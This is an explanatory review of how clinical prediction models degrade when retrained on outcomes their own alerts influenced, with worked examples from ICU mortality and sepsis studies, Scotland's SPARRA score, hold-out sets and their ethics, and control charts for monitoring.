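Adam and colleagues proposed detecting the loop by comparing the model's sensitivity before and after deployment. Suppose the model in the example with 1,000 patients flags 70 of the 100 who would die under full treatment, a sensitivity of 70%. After deployment, 180 patients it wrongly flagged also die, so its recorded sensitivity rises to 89% (250 of 280 deaths). A statistical test can show whether such a rise is larger than chance would explain.

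| Initial false positive rate | Training records | New records needed to detect the loop | False positive rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19% |

With 1,000 training records, the test detected the loop before the false positive rate had risen. With only 100, it detected the loop after few new patients, but by then the model had already deteriorated badly. These results come from XGBoost with a fixed threshold and shuffled records, so the loop was the only thing changing.

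On a real ward, sensitivity can also rise because the patients have changed, or because alerts prompt the orders that create a sepsis label. It can fall because treatment works, as in the TREWS example. If some false alarms led to deaths and some correct alarms led to rescues, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect neither.

A developer who suspects a feedback loop can discard doubtful records before retraining. Adam and colleagues tried removing every new patient the model had flagged, a random selection of patients labelled as deaths, or the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident. For the last two methods, they used the rise in the death rate to estimate how many patients to remove. Removing every flagged patient worked best and came close to an ideal method that removes only the false labels. Random removal did nearly as well. Removing the least confident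 cases did worst, although it seems the most sensible method because a false alarm should be more likely just above the threshold.

Part of this success may be unrelated to the feedback loop. In the same database, discarding flagged patients improved the AUC even in simulations without any feedback. The method also has a drawback. The only deaths left in the new training data are those the model failed to flag, so almost all its data on high-risk patients comes from before deployment. If a new drug halved those patients' risk, retraining would not update the model's predictions to reflect it.

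### Simpler models and human correction

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, followed up with neural networks and added data sets on income and credit risk. In the process they named error amplification, a model's errors corrupt later labels until the model learns to predict its own outputs. Their definition excludes cases where a correct prediction leads to a patient being saved, which they regard as a separate problem that needs different methods. They mostly assumed that every false alarm changed a label, as it might in a fully automatic system.

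The initial threshold affected the model's later performance. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of cases caught against the share of alarms that are correct. On the intensive-care data, this threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a false positive rate of 9% had a slightly lower F1 score at first but a better AUC on average after 2002. Adam and colleagues suggest that developers choose the threshold by simulating several years of updates before deployment.

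They found a similar trade-off in choosing a model. Their largest neural network outperformed logistic regression when there was enough data and no error amplification. But it deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because a more flexible model can fit the false labels more closely. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference. Standard techniques for reducing overfitting slowed the decline substantially.

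Adam and colleagues used the income data to test whether updating a model more often does extra harm. It did not if the developer kept all the old data, but it did if each update dropped the oldest records, because the altered labels soon made up a larger share of the remaining data.

Doctors who sometimes overrule the model may slow its deterioration. In the simulation, one model had a 20% false positive rate and half of its false alarms changed a label, while another had a 10% rate and all of its false alarms did. Both initially corrupted about the same number of records, but the first deteriorated less. Human correction removed errors at random, including those about which the model was very confident, whereas raising the threshold removed only borderline ones. Real doctors may find it harder to overrule a confident prediction, which would shrink the advantage.

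More elaborate ways of finding the false labels, such as removing each record in turn and checking whether the model improves, did not beat the simple rule from 2020. Discarding all flagged cases was again the best remedy on the intensive-care and income data. On the credit data, none of the methods that tried to identify individual false labels did better than chance. Adam and colleagues also suggested asking clinicians for their opinion on a random selection of patients just before and just after they see a prediction. This would measure the model's influence directly, which a silent trial can't do because nobody sees the scores.

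### Treatment that works, and two models on one ward

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the opposite loop, in which staff act on a prediction and prevent the outcome. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the source of the MIMIC data. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatment worked.

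In the first scenario, a hospital deploys a model that predicts death and later retrains it. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. If these are percentage points, a model that started with 80% specificity would go from 180 false alarms among 900 survivors to 261 after a 9-point loss, or 531 after a 39-point loss.

After retraining on the rescued patients' records, the model ranks similar new patients as lower risk. The hospital must then lower the threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths, which flags more people who would have survived. False alarms multiply here because patients who would have died appear in the records as survivors. They also multiplied in the 2020 simulation, where patients who should have lived appeared as deaths. A hospital therefore can't use a rising false positive rate to determine whether its model has been causing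 deaths or preventing them.

In the second scenario, a hospital deploys a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It later uses records from that period to train a second model, which predicts death. At 90% sensitivity, the second model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower, even though that model had never been in use.

Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it may also prevent deaths. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with worrying kidney results would develop kidney injury under usual care, and that half of those 40 would die. The alert prevents half of the injuries, leaving 20 injuries and 10 deaths. A mortality model trained on these records estimates that such patients have a 10% risk of dying, when their risk under usual care is 20%. The 10% forecast is correct as long as the kidney alert stays on and staff respond to it as before. If the hospital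 switches the alert off, or sells the mortality model to a hospital without one, the model will understate the risk by half. Checking how the mortality model had been used would reveal no feedback loop, because it has never been used. The Google engineers described this kind of hidden loop in 2015.

In the third scenario, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This can happen without retraining. If both models make a prediction at 08:00 and the kidney alert leads a doctor to change a patient's drugs at 08:15, the 08:00 estimate of the risk of death is then out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that fresh measurements would solve the problem, but collecting them can be costly or impractical.

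Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in all their simulations. They recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a model has influenced. This log would need to cover every model on the ward, since the developer of a mortality score can't otherwise know which patients a kidney alert affected. It would also need to include the scores that staff saw and ignored.

### How much the simulations prove

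These studies used real patients' records but simulated the models' influence. The researchers chose how often clinicians followed a model and how often doing so changed a patient's outcome. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimates of how fast a model deteriorates are wrong too. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how closely staff will follow a model or how well the resulting treatment will work.

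The most extreme version of the 2020 simulation is hard to believe. With complete trust, the first model in the example with 1,000 patients raises the number of deaths from 100 to 280. No intensive-care unit could almost triple its death rate without someone investigating, and doctors don't usually withdraw treatment because of a single score. A milder version is more plausible and harder to notice. If only one false alarm in 20 led to a death, nine more patients would die, raising the death rate from 10% to 10.9%. Ordinary variation in how ill the patients are could hide that increase, so a control chart might take a long time to detect it.

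The objection applies more to the size of the effect than to its existence. A model retrained on different labels will generally make different predictions, whatever one assumes about doctors. But the simulations can't establish how many labels change in a working hospital.

There is little field evidence on this problem. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that 66% of studies of sepsis models in use did not report how accurate the models were in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. A decline alone doesn't show that a feedback loop caused it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that researchers have developed and tested updating methods mainly in research databases. Those databases lack the interaction between clinicians and a live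 model that causes the problem.

Successful retraining in such conditions is therefore weak evidence that retraining is safe later on. For example, *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, by de Hond, Kant and colleagues, tested an existing model in a new setting and retrained it. HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* reports that the model's predictions improved significantly. But the model was retrained to adapt it before use there, so the study shows the benefit of retraining for a new population and does not test the feedback loop.

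### One hundred alerts in Toronto

The closest thing to a field study comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where a model called CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration in patients on medical wards since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model could be retrained safely. Two of them had also worked on the 2020 and 2022 simulations.

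They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed the clinicians and reviewed the charts. Clinicians said they had expected the alert in 36 cases, agreed with it in 30 and disagreed with it in 34. Agreement was associated with later actions, but this doesn't prove that the alert caused them, because clinicians who agree that a patient is deteriorating might well have acted anyway, especially if they had expected the alert.

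From the surveys and charts, the team estimated how often an alert prevented deterioration. The closest rate they had simulated was 10%. At that rate, they calculated that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, a much smaller effect than the worst-case simulations suggested. The effects add up, however, so five retrainings could lower the AUC by up to 10%, which would matter for most hospital models.

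The study observed events only up to the clinicians' actions. The 10% figure rests partly on judgement, and the retraining was only simulated. If ten of the 100 sampled alerts prevented deterioration, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. CHARTwatch operates on general wards, so its results may not carry over to intensive care, where staff watch patients more closely and may learn less from an alert.

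Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy: before retraining, they removed every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, because the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They report that this may help, but it could also distort the predicted risks. In the TREWS example, 36 of 100 flagged patients went into septic shock. Removing the other 64 would leave only flagged patients who had septic shock, so the retrained model would learn that flagged patients face a risk close to 100%. Its ranking of patients, and therefore its AUC, might still be good.

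No published study appears to have retrained a working clinical model on records it had influenced and then measured how much worse it predicted outcomes in new patients. Some hospitals that fitted version 2 of Epic's sepsis model to their own records may have done this retraining without measuring its effect. A direct test would fit one version to all recent records and another to patients from a hold-out set, then compare the two on new patients for whom staff saw no score. The two training sets would have to be the same size, since a model trained on fewer patients would usually do worse even without a feedback loop.

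## Replacing a risk score that doctors already use: emergency admissions in Scotland

Developers trained the newest version of Scotland's national risk score on data from patients whose doctors could already see scores from the previous version. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland's health service has used it since 2006. Public Health Scotland now calculates scores every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a page by some of the developers. General practitioners (GPs) with approval to handle the data can look up their patients' scores. A high score may lead a GP to offer closer follow-up, but SPARRA doesn't prescribe a particular action.

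Version 3, introduced in 2012, consists of four logistic regressions for overlapping groups, such as frail people over 75 and children under 16. Someone who belongs to several groups gets the highest of their scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the records of 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. It combines several decision-tree models and groups diagnoses and prescriptions that tend to occur together into 30 patterns. Version 4 also changes the label from emergency admission to emergency admission or death, so that dying at home doesn't count as a good outcome.

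On held-out test records, version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The difference is small, but among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's group included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission. Liley and colleagues also estimate that, if one admission in five is avoidable, GPs using version 4 could prevent 3,000 admissions by intervening with about 1,500 fewer patients than they would need to with version 3.

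These figures may overstate version 4's advantage, because the test records come from years when GPs could see version 3's scores. If GPs acted on those scores and prevented admissions, version 3 would seem to overstate risk, while version 4 would have learned the lower rates. Version 4 was better calibrated for people whose two scores differed by more than ten percentage points, but this could be because it is a better model or because its training data reflected GPs' responses to version 3. The test also counted deaths, which version 3 was not designed to predict, although deaths without an earlier admission made up only 5% of the outcomes.

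### How a more accurate score could misdirect care

Suppose GPs have time to follow up 1,000 patients and must choose between two groups of that size. Under usual care, 40% of group A and 30% of group B would have an emergency admission. Follow-up halves the risk in either group. Version 3 predicts both risks correctly, so the GPs follow up group A, and 20% of its patients have an emergency admission. Version 4 learns from those records.

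| Score GPs see | Group A | Group B | Group followed up | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 40% | 30% | A | 200 + 300 = 500 |
| Version 4 | 20% | 30% | B | 400 + 150 = 550 |
| The higher of the two | 40% | 30% | A | 200 + 300 = 500 |

If version 4 simply replaces version 3, group A loses the follow-up that had made it look safe, and 50 more people go into hospital. Liley and colleagues recognised this danger but could not measure it. Version 3 was available throughout Scotland, so they had no current data on care without it. The claim that GPs' responses lowered the rates from which version 4 learned is therefore an inference. Closer follow-up might also uncover problems that need hospital treatment, in which case version 4 would overstate the risk under usual care.

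Ideally, GPs would look at version 3's score and act on it, then do the same with version 4's, because version 4 learned to predict the risk that remains after a response to version 3. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs the higher of the two scores. In their tests, this slightly reduced the AUC and worsened calibration. But the outcomes in those tests already included any effect of version 3, so the worse calibration doesn't show that the higher score is a worse estimate of usual-care risk.

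The proposal protects group A, but it can show GPs the wrong score when a group's usual-care risk has changed since 2012. If a new medicine has cut that risk from 40% to 15%, GPs will still see 40%. If the risk has risen to 60% and follow-up halves it, version 4 learns 30% and GPs see 40%, which is 20 points too low. The Vallejos Group's undated page says that version 4 will soon replace version 3 across Scotland and does not mention the higher-score rule, so Public Health Scotland may have chosen a different arrangement.

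### Why refitting introduces bias

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* explains the general problem. Let X be a patient's inputs and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for an emergency admission. The first score, ρ₀, and its successor, ρ₁, estimate different quantities:

- ρ₀(X) estimates P(Y = 1 | X)
- ρ₁(X) estimates P(Y = 1 | X, do[ρ₀(X)])

The term do[ρ₀(X)] means that someone has calculated the first score and shown it to people who can act on it. This is no longer true once ρ₁ replaces ρ₀, so even a perfect ρ₁ estimates risk under care informed by the old score, after that care has ended.

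The paper gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Suppose 30% of patients would be admitted within a year if they kept taking it, and 15% if they stopped. The first score reflects this danger, so doctors take 800 of 1,000 patients off the drug. Within the year, 120 of those 800 are admitted, as are 60 of the 200 who continue. The developer fits the new score to the inputs from the start of the year, when all 1,000 were taking the drug, and finds a risk of 18%. The drug now seems to add three percentage points of risk instead of 15, so doctors who rely on the new score have less reason to stop it.

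Better statistical methods don't remove the bias. The paper proves that performance can fall from one version to the next even as the fitting method improves, which could lead a health service to reject a better model. Repeated refitting can also make the scores oscillate or converge, as in the intensive-care calculations. Refitting is safe if nobody acts on the score, for example if surgeons use a prediction of death after heart surgery only to tell patients their prognosis.

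### Holding out some patients

A developer can avoid the bias by training the new model on a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of people whose doctors don't see a score. These people lose any benefit of the score, but if the group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, turn this trade-off into a formula. If N is the number of people and n the number held out, the total cost is

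- ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Cost could mean the number of cases of a disease, or include the side effects of treatment. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but each additional person improves the model less than the last. The best holdout size is where the harm of holding out one more person equals the benefit to everyone who gets a score.

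Suppose that 10% of 100,000 people would develop a disease under usual care, and that a perfect score would reduce this to 8%. Suppose also that using a model trained on n people gives a disease rate of 8% plus 2/n. Training on 100 people then gives no benefit over usual care, while training on 1,000 lowers the rate to 8.2%.

| People held out | Cases among them | Cases among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
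| 100 | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8,118 | 8,218 |
| 3,162 | 316 | 7,808 | 8,124 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,218 | 8,218 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 5,605 | 8,605 |

For a curve of the form k₂(n) = c + a/n, the best size is approximately √(aN/(k₁ − c)), which here is √(2 × 100,000/0.02) = 3,162. This size grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a slightly too large size over one that is too small. In the example, holding out 2,000 too many people adds about 16 cases, while 2,000 too few adds 69.

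They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new model every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest predicted risk. One way of estimating how the expected number of cases changes with hold-out size gave a best size of 10,271 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years differed by eight (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They did not have the original patient data, so they used artificial data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

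In practice, k₂(n) is the hardest part to estimate. A developer can fit models to samples of different sizes and measure their errors, but must also know how much harm those errors cause. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using expert opinion or giving some patients scores from deliberately weaker models. They admit that the second option is ethically questionable.

They also prove that hold-out sets have an advantage in large populations. Their proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that the extra harm is proportional to a score's squared error. Under these assumptions, the extra harm grows at least in proportion to the population if the score is never updated or is refitted on influenced records. With a hold-out set, and more frequent updates as the population grows, the harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the population becomes eight times as large,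 the harm then becomes four times as large, instead of at least eight times.

The assumption about drift may not hold strongly for SPARRA. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when they used it to predict admissions from 2015 to 2018. Frequent updates may therefore be unnecessary. However, GPs could see version 3 throughout that period, so the test shows that risks were stable with the score in use, but not whether they would have been stable under usual care.

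Version 3's influence on a new hold-out set in Scotland would also take time to fade. Patients might still have care plans prompted by an earlier score, and GPs might have learned from years of scores which patients to worry about. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some doctors could treat only held-out patients, which would reduce the second problem if those doctors had not recently used the score. Since SPARRA predicts admissions over 12 months, Public Health Scotland would have to withhold scores for at least a year.

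### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A causal model like the one Sperrin and colleagues proposed for sepsis alerts could keep every patient's score available. An analyst estimates the risk with and without a stated treatment, such as extra follow-up, by comparing patients who got the treatment with similar patients who did not.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same SPARRA score and half are housebound. Without follow-up, 60% of the housebound patients and 20% of the others would have an emergency admission. Follow-up halves both risks, and GPs offer it mostly to the housebound.

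| | Patients | Admissions | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound, follow-up | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Housebound, no follow-up | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Not housebound, follow-up | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Not housebound, no follow-up | 400 | 80 | 20% |

An ordinary refit gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 27%. Comparing everyone who had follow-up with everyone who did not gives 26% and 28%, as if follow-up hardly helped. A causal analysis calculates the risk separately for each group and then weights the groups by their share of all patients:

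- risk under treatment a = Σ P(Y = 1 | X, L = l, A = a) × P(L = l | X), summed over the values l

Here A is the treatment, and L is any further fact that affects both treatment and outcome. In this case, L is whether the patient is housebound. Without follow-up, the risk is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. With follow-up, it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Both estimates are correct, although no patient was held out.

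As with the sepsis alerts, the records must contain every important reason for giving follow-up, and each kind of patient must include some people who received it and some who didn't. If the records don't show who is housebound, the analyst is left with the misleading 26% and 28%. The follow-up must also be roughly the same for everyone. A phone call and a monthly home visit may have very different effects, and a single estimate for "follow-up" would mix them.

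SPARRA is poorly suited to this approach because GPs can respond to a score in many ways, and Scotland does not collect primary care data centrally, apart from prescriptions. The database may therefore omit both the follow-up and the reason for it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, say that no part of the health system yet collects complete enough data for this kind of causal modelling. That is probably too broad a claim for treatments such as drugs given in hospital, but it seems right for a GP's decision to monitor a patient more closely.

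An analyst can't recover the usual-care risk without information about treatment. Suppose 20% of patients with an old score of 40% were admitted. Follow-up may have halved their risk, or it may have had no effect while the usual-care risk fell to 20%. Older records don't settle the question, because the analyst still has to know how much of the change since then came from the score.

A health service could make the analysis easier by specifying in advance what doctors must do at each level of risk. But this would take away their discretion, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom the score would then be regulated as a medical device.

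### Logging who saw the score

A log of each use of the score could show which patients it might have affected. The log would record the score's version, the number displayed, who opened the score and when, and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues recommended something similar for intensive care.

With a simple log of which scores GPs opened, the developer can calculate a limit on the bias. Suppose GPs opened the scores of 3% of the patients in a group, and 38% of the whole group had an emergency admission. If opening a score affects only that patient, at most 3% of outcomes could have changed, so the usual-care risk must lie between 35% and 41%. The developer could then refit the model with little concern. If GPs had opened 60% of the scores, the same calculation would leave almost any risk possible.

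In that case, the analyst could compare patients whose scores GPs opened with similar patients whose scores went unopened. But GPs may look up the patients who worry them most, so this comparison also requires a record of their reasons. Practices without approval to see SPARRA scores might provide another comparison group, though they may differ from other practices in staffing or in the patients they serve.

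A log also can't show what a GP would have done without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how much a score contributed to a decision, even when the decision is on record. A GP who opens a score and arranges a home visit may have planned the visit already. Asking GPs for their opinion just before and just after they see a score, as Adam and colleagues suggested for other models, would help to separate the score's effect from what the GP already intended.

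### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

Doctors have a duty to use information that could help their patients. A hold-out set prevents them from doing so for some patients, mainly to benefit others. The patients in the hold-out set may not know that a score was available, and would reasonably expect their doctor to use it.

Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternatives also cause harm. If a health service never updates a score, or updates it on influenced records, everyone may get worse predictions, including high-risk patients whose risk now seems low. Held-out patients still have access to every treatment and to their doctor's judgement. In the hold-out example, going without a score causes about 63 extra cases among the 3,162 people held out. Giving everyone a score no better than usual care would lead to about 1,900 more cases than using the best hold-out size. For a health service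 trying to reduce total cases, this is a strong argument for holding patients out, but the objection remains that 63 people became ill for the benefit of others.

A hold-out set resembles the control group of a randomised trial, but the usual justification for a trial doesn't apply. Researchers may assign patients at random when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. A health service that uses a risk score already believes the score helps. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out set also differs from a trial in purpose, because it is used to maintain a benefit that would otherwise decline rather than to learn about a possible improvement. That purpose may justify the policy for the population, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the patients held out.

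The benefit may be less certain than this argument assumes. A model can predict admissions well without helping anyone to prevent them, and Liley and colleagues say that SPARRA's real-world effectiveness will be complex to evaluate. A health service could therefore introduce a new score through a randomised trial and use the control group's records to train the next version. Researchers in Wales have already tested a similar admission score in a trial that introduced it to GP practices in random order. However, once a trial has shown a benefit, this uncertainty can't justify the next hold-out set.

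Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them could be less accurate for groups who rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues suggest that holding out whole practices or areas may be a better compromise. Every patient at a practice would then get the same standard of care, but care would differ between areas. The chosen areas would also have to represent the population.

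They think a hold-out set without consent could be defensible for SPARRA, because the outcome is usually not imminent and the score is a small part of a GP's decision. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they call it a gross violation of research ethics, since a missed alert could quickly lead to death and patients may be too ill to consent. This judgement depends on the alerts being helpful, which studies of version 1 give reason to doubt. Tarabichi and colleagues' randomised trial also compared emergency care with and without a sepsis warning. Until such an alert is known to help, withholding it from some patients may be easier to justify than relying on it for everyone.

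## Monitoring when treatment hides the outcome: readmission and postoperative nausea

A hospital that shows every patient's score has no hold-out set, but it still has to notice when its model fails. Suppose its dashboard shows that fewer flagged patients are having the predicted outcome than last year. The model may have decayed, so that its predictions no longer match the usual-care risk, or the care it prompts may be working. (A language test that catches fewer memorised essays than before poses a similar puzzle.)

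A hospital might use a model to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. If the model flags 200 patients and gives each a 30% risk, the hospital expects 60 to return. Staff may offer flagged patients a follow-up appointment.

| What has happened | Usual-care risk | Follow-up | Readmissions | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 30% | none | 60 | 30% |
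| The care works | 30% | halves the risk | 30 | 15% |
| The model has decayed | 15% | none | 30 | 15% |
| The model has decayed and the care works | 60% | halves the risk | 60 | 30% |

The second and third rows look the same on the dashboard, though the hospital should keep the model in one case and repair it in the other. In the last row the model seems perfect, but it understates the usual-care risk by half. If the hospital cut the follow-up programme, 120 patients would be readmitted instead of 60.

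### Why ordinary checks can't tell the difference

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the standard checks. One raises an alarm if recent inputs differ from those in a reference period by more than a set amount. Another raises an alarm if accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin since validation. When labels aren't available yet, a hospital can check whether the spread of the model's predictions has changed.

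Checking inputs or predictions can't distinguish the four rows, because patients might arrive with the same ages, diagnoses and blood results in all of them. Tracking accuracy raises the same alarm in the second and third rows and none in the last. Adam and colleagues' test for a rise in sensitivity after launch can't distinguish the second and third rows either, because sensitivity falls in both.

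The distortion can be large. Ansari and colleagues simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while its alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the model has decayed, so a hospital can't assume it is good news. Guan and colleagues cite a study of acute kidney injury models over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients about as well but their calibration got worse. They also cite four models for predicting hospital deaths, tested on 1.83 million records from Maryland, which worked well for more than a year and then gradually declined.

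### What a readmission chart could check

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues used a hypothetical readmission model to compare monitoring methods that take treatment into account. The model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. The clinician sees both predictions and decides whether to schedule the appointment.

All their methods use a control chart, which plots a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. Suppose the hospital requires a positive predictive value of at least 60%. Each flagged patient who stays out of hospital adds 0.6 to a running sum, and each who returns subtracts 0.4. At 60%, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If the true predictive value drops to 40%, the sum grows by an average of 0.2 per flagged patient and reaches about 20 after 100 patients, whereas chance alone would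 rarely take it past 10. The chart uses the largest sum over all possible starting dates, so earlier good results don't offset a recent decline. This design, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), dates from 1954.

The team considered three criteria. The loosest requires the average positive and negative predictive values to stay above set levels. (Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome.) Hospital staff can easily interpret an alarm about these averages, but a model can get worse for one group and better for another while its averages stay the same.

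A stricter criterion sets separate levels for groups that the hospital lists in advance, such as patients over 80. The hospital then needs enough data to set a level for each group. It must also raise the control limits, because a chart that checks many groups is more likely to give a false alarm.

The strictest criterion is that the model is not overconfident about any kind of patient. For a tolerance δ, this means:

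- if the predicted risk is above 50%, the true risk is at most δ below it
- if the predicted risk is below 50%, the true risk is at most δ above it

With a tolerance of two percentage points, a prediction of 10% fails if the true risk is 13% but passes if it is 2%. An alarm may come from a very small group, or from a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

### Ordinary care or randomised follow-up

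The data can come from ordinary care, where clinicians decide who gets follow-up, or from a scheme that assigns follow-up at random with known probabilities. These probabilities can still favour the option the model recommends. In the simulation, when the model predicted that follow-up would cut a patient's risk by 50 points, clinicians in ordinary care scheduled it 95% of the time and the random scheme assigned it 73% of the time.

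To estimate predictive values under each option, the analyst gives extra weight to patients who got an option that was unlikely for them. If the hospital assigns options at random, the weights are known. If clinicians choose as usual, the hospital must first run the model for a while to learn their habits, and then assume that the records contain every important reason for their follow-up decisions. The overconfidence check needs no weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option that patient received.

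In the simulation, the true risks moved 10 or 20 percentage points towards 50% after the 500th patient. The change affected either patients with follow-up or those without, and within that set it applied to everyone, to a group on the hospital's list, or to a group that matched nothing on the list. This gave 12 settings. The team set the control limits to allow a false alarm in at most 10% of runs of 4,000 patients.

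| Chart | Needs with ordinary care | Needs with random assignment | Speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | A period to learn clinicians' habits; no hidden reasons for follow-up; both options in use for every kind of patient | Both options in use for every kind of patient | Slower than the overconfidence chart |
| Group predictive values | The same, plus a level for each group | The same, plus a level for each group | Sometimes ahead of the average chart and sometimes behind |
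| Overconfidence | No hidden reasons for follow-up | No further assumption | Fastest of the three, and similar with both kinds of data |
| Average values, ignoring treatment | – | – | Fastest if the change affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other settings |

Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up and slowed detection when the change affected patients without it. Follow-up was less common in ordinary care, so random assignment produced more patients with follow-up and fewer without. The benefit was greater for the two charts that use weights.

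The chart that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to signal a change, but only because clinicians' responses had already lowered the observed predictive value before the true risks changed. It also has no reliable false alarm rate, because its alarms depend on how often clinicians follow the model.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence chart with ordinary-care data is a reasonable choice here, though the hospital may have to recalibrate the model first. But their simulated clinicians didn't base their choices on information missing from the data. Suppose half the patients with the same record live alone, which the database doesn't show. Their readmission risk is 30% without follow-up and 18% with it, while the other half's risks are 10% and 6%. The model correctly predicts the averages, 20% and 12%. If clinicians give follow-up only to those who live alone,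 18% of patients with follow-up return instead of the predicted 12%, and the chart raises a false alarm that randomly assigning follow-up would have prevented.

The charts also correct only for treatment. The team lists other possible distortions, such as clinicians consulting the model only for difficult cases or too early in a patient's stay.

### When a fixed rule decides who gets help

Many hospitals don't let clinicians choose which patients get help. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of offering help to every patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a common readmission score. An analyst then has no patients above the cut-off who went without help, and so none to give extra weight.

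The hospital could pause the programme for a few months and measure accuracy then, but it would have to find other work for the staff who run it. In a randomised trial, the staff keep running the programme, and the control group gives an unbiased measure of accuracy under usual care, but the analyst does not use the treatment group's data.

Chen and colleagues developed a method that uses both groups. They fit a second model to the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk of readmission without treatment. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission. Another calculation starts from treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the estimated effect of treatment. The final figure averages these two results with the result from the control group. In tests on artificial and real data, this method picked the better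 of two prediction models more often than using the control group alone. Its advantage depends on good estimates of risk and treatment effect, which are hard to get from a small trial.

### A control chart for untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues designed a chart for models that predict only the risk under usual care. The chart uses only untreated patients. It checks calibration because the AUC and sensitivity are misleading in this group, as in the TREWS example. Although few high-risk patients remain untreated, their outcomes can still show whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event.

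For a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the chart works as follows:

1. The analyst takes a starting group of untreated patients and estimates how often those at each predicted risk feel sick.
2. For each new untreated patient, the analyst subtracts the expected frequency from the outcome. At an expected frequency of 30%, a patient who feels sick contributes 0.7 and one who doesn't contributes −0.3. The full method also weights these differences by predicted risk.
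3. The chart adds up the differences from every possible starting date and keeps the largest total in either direction.
4. A computer generates many imaginary sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming that nothing has changed. The analyst sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these sets, such as 10%, would ever cross it.
5. If the real total crosses the limit, staff investigate.

The analyst updates the expected frequencies as patients arrive, using only earlier patients, and recalculates the limit each time. If one of two assumptions holds, this keeps the false alarm rate under control even when clinicians start treating different patients. In the simulations, however, there were too many false alarms when the starting group was too small.

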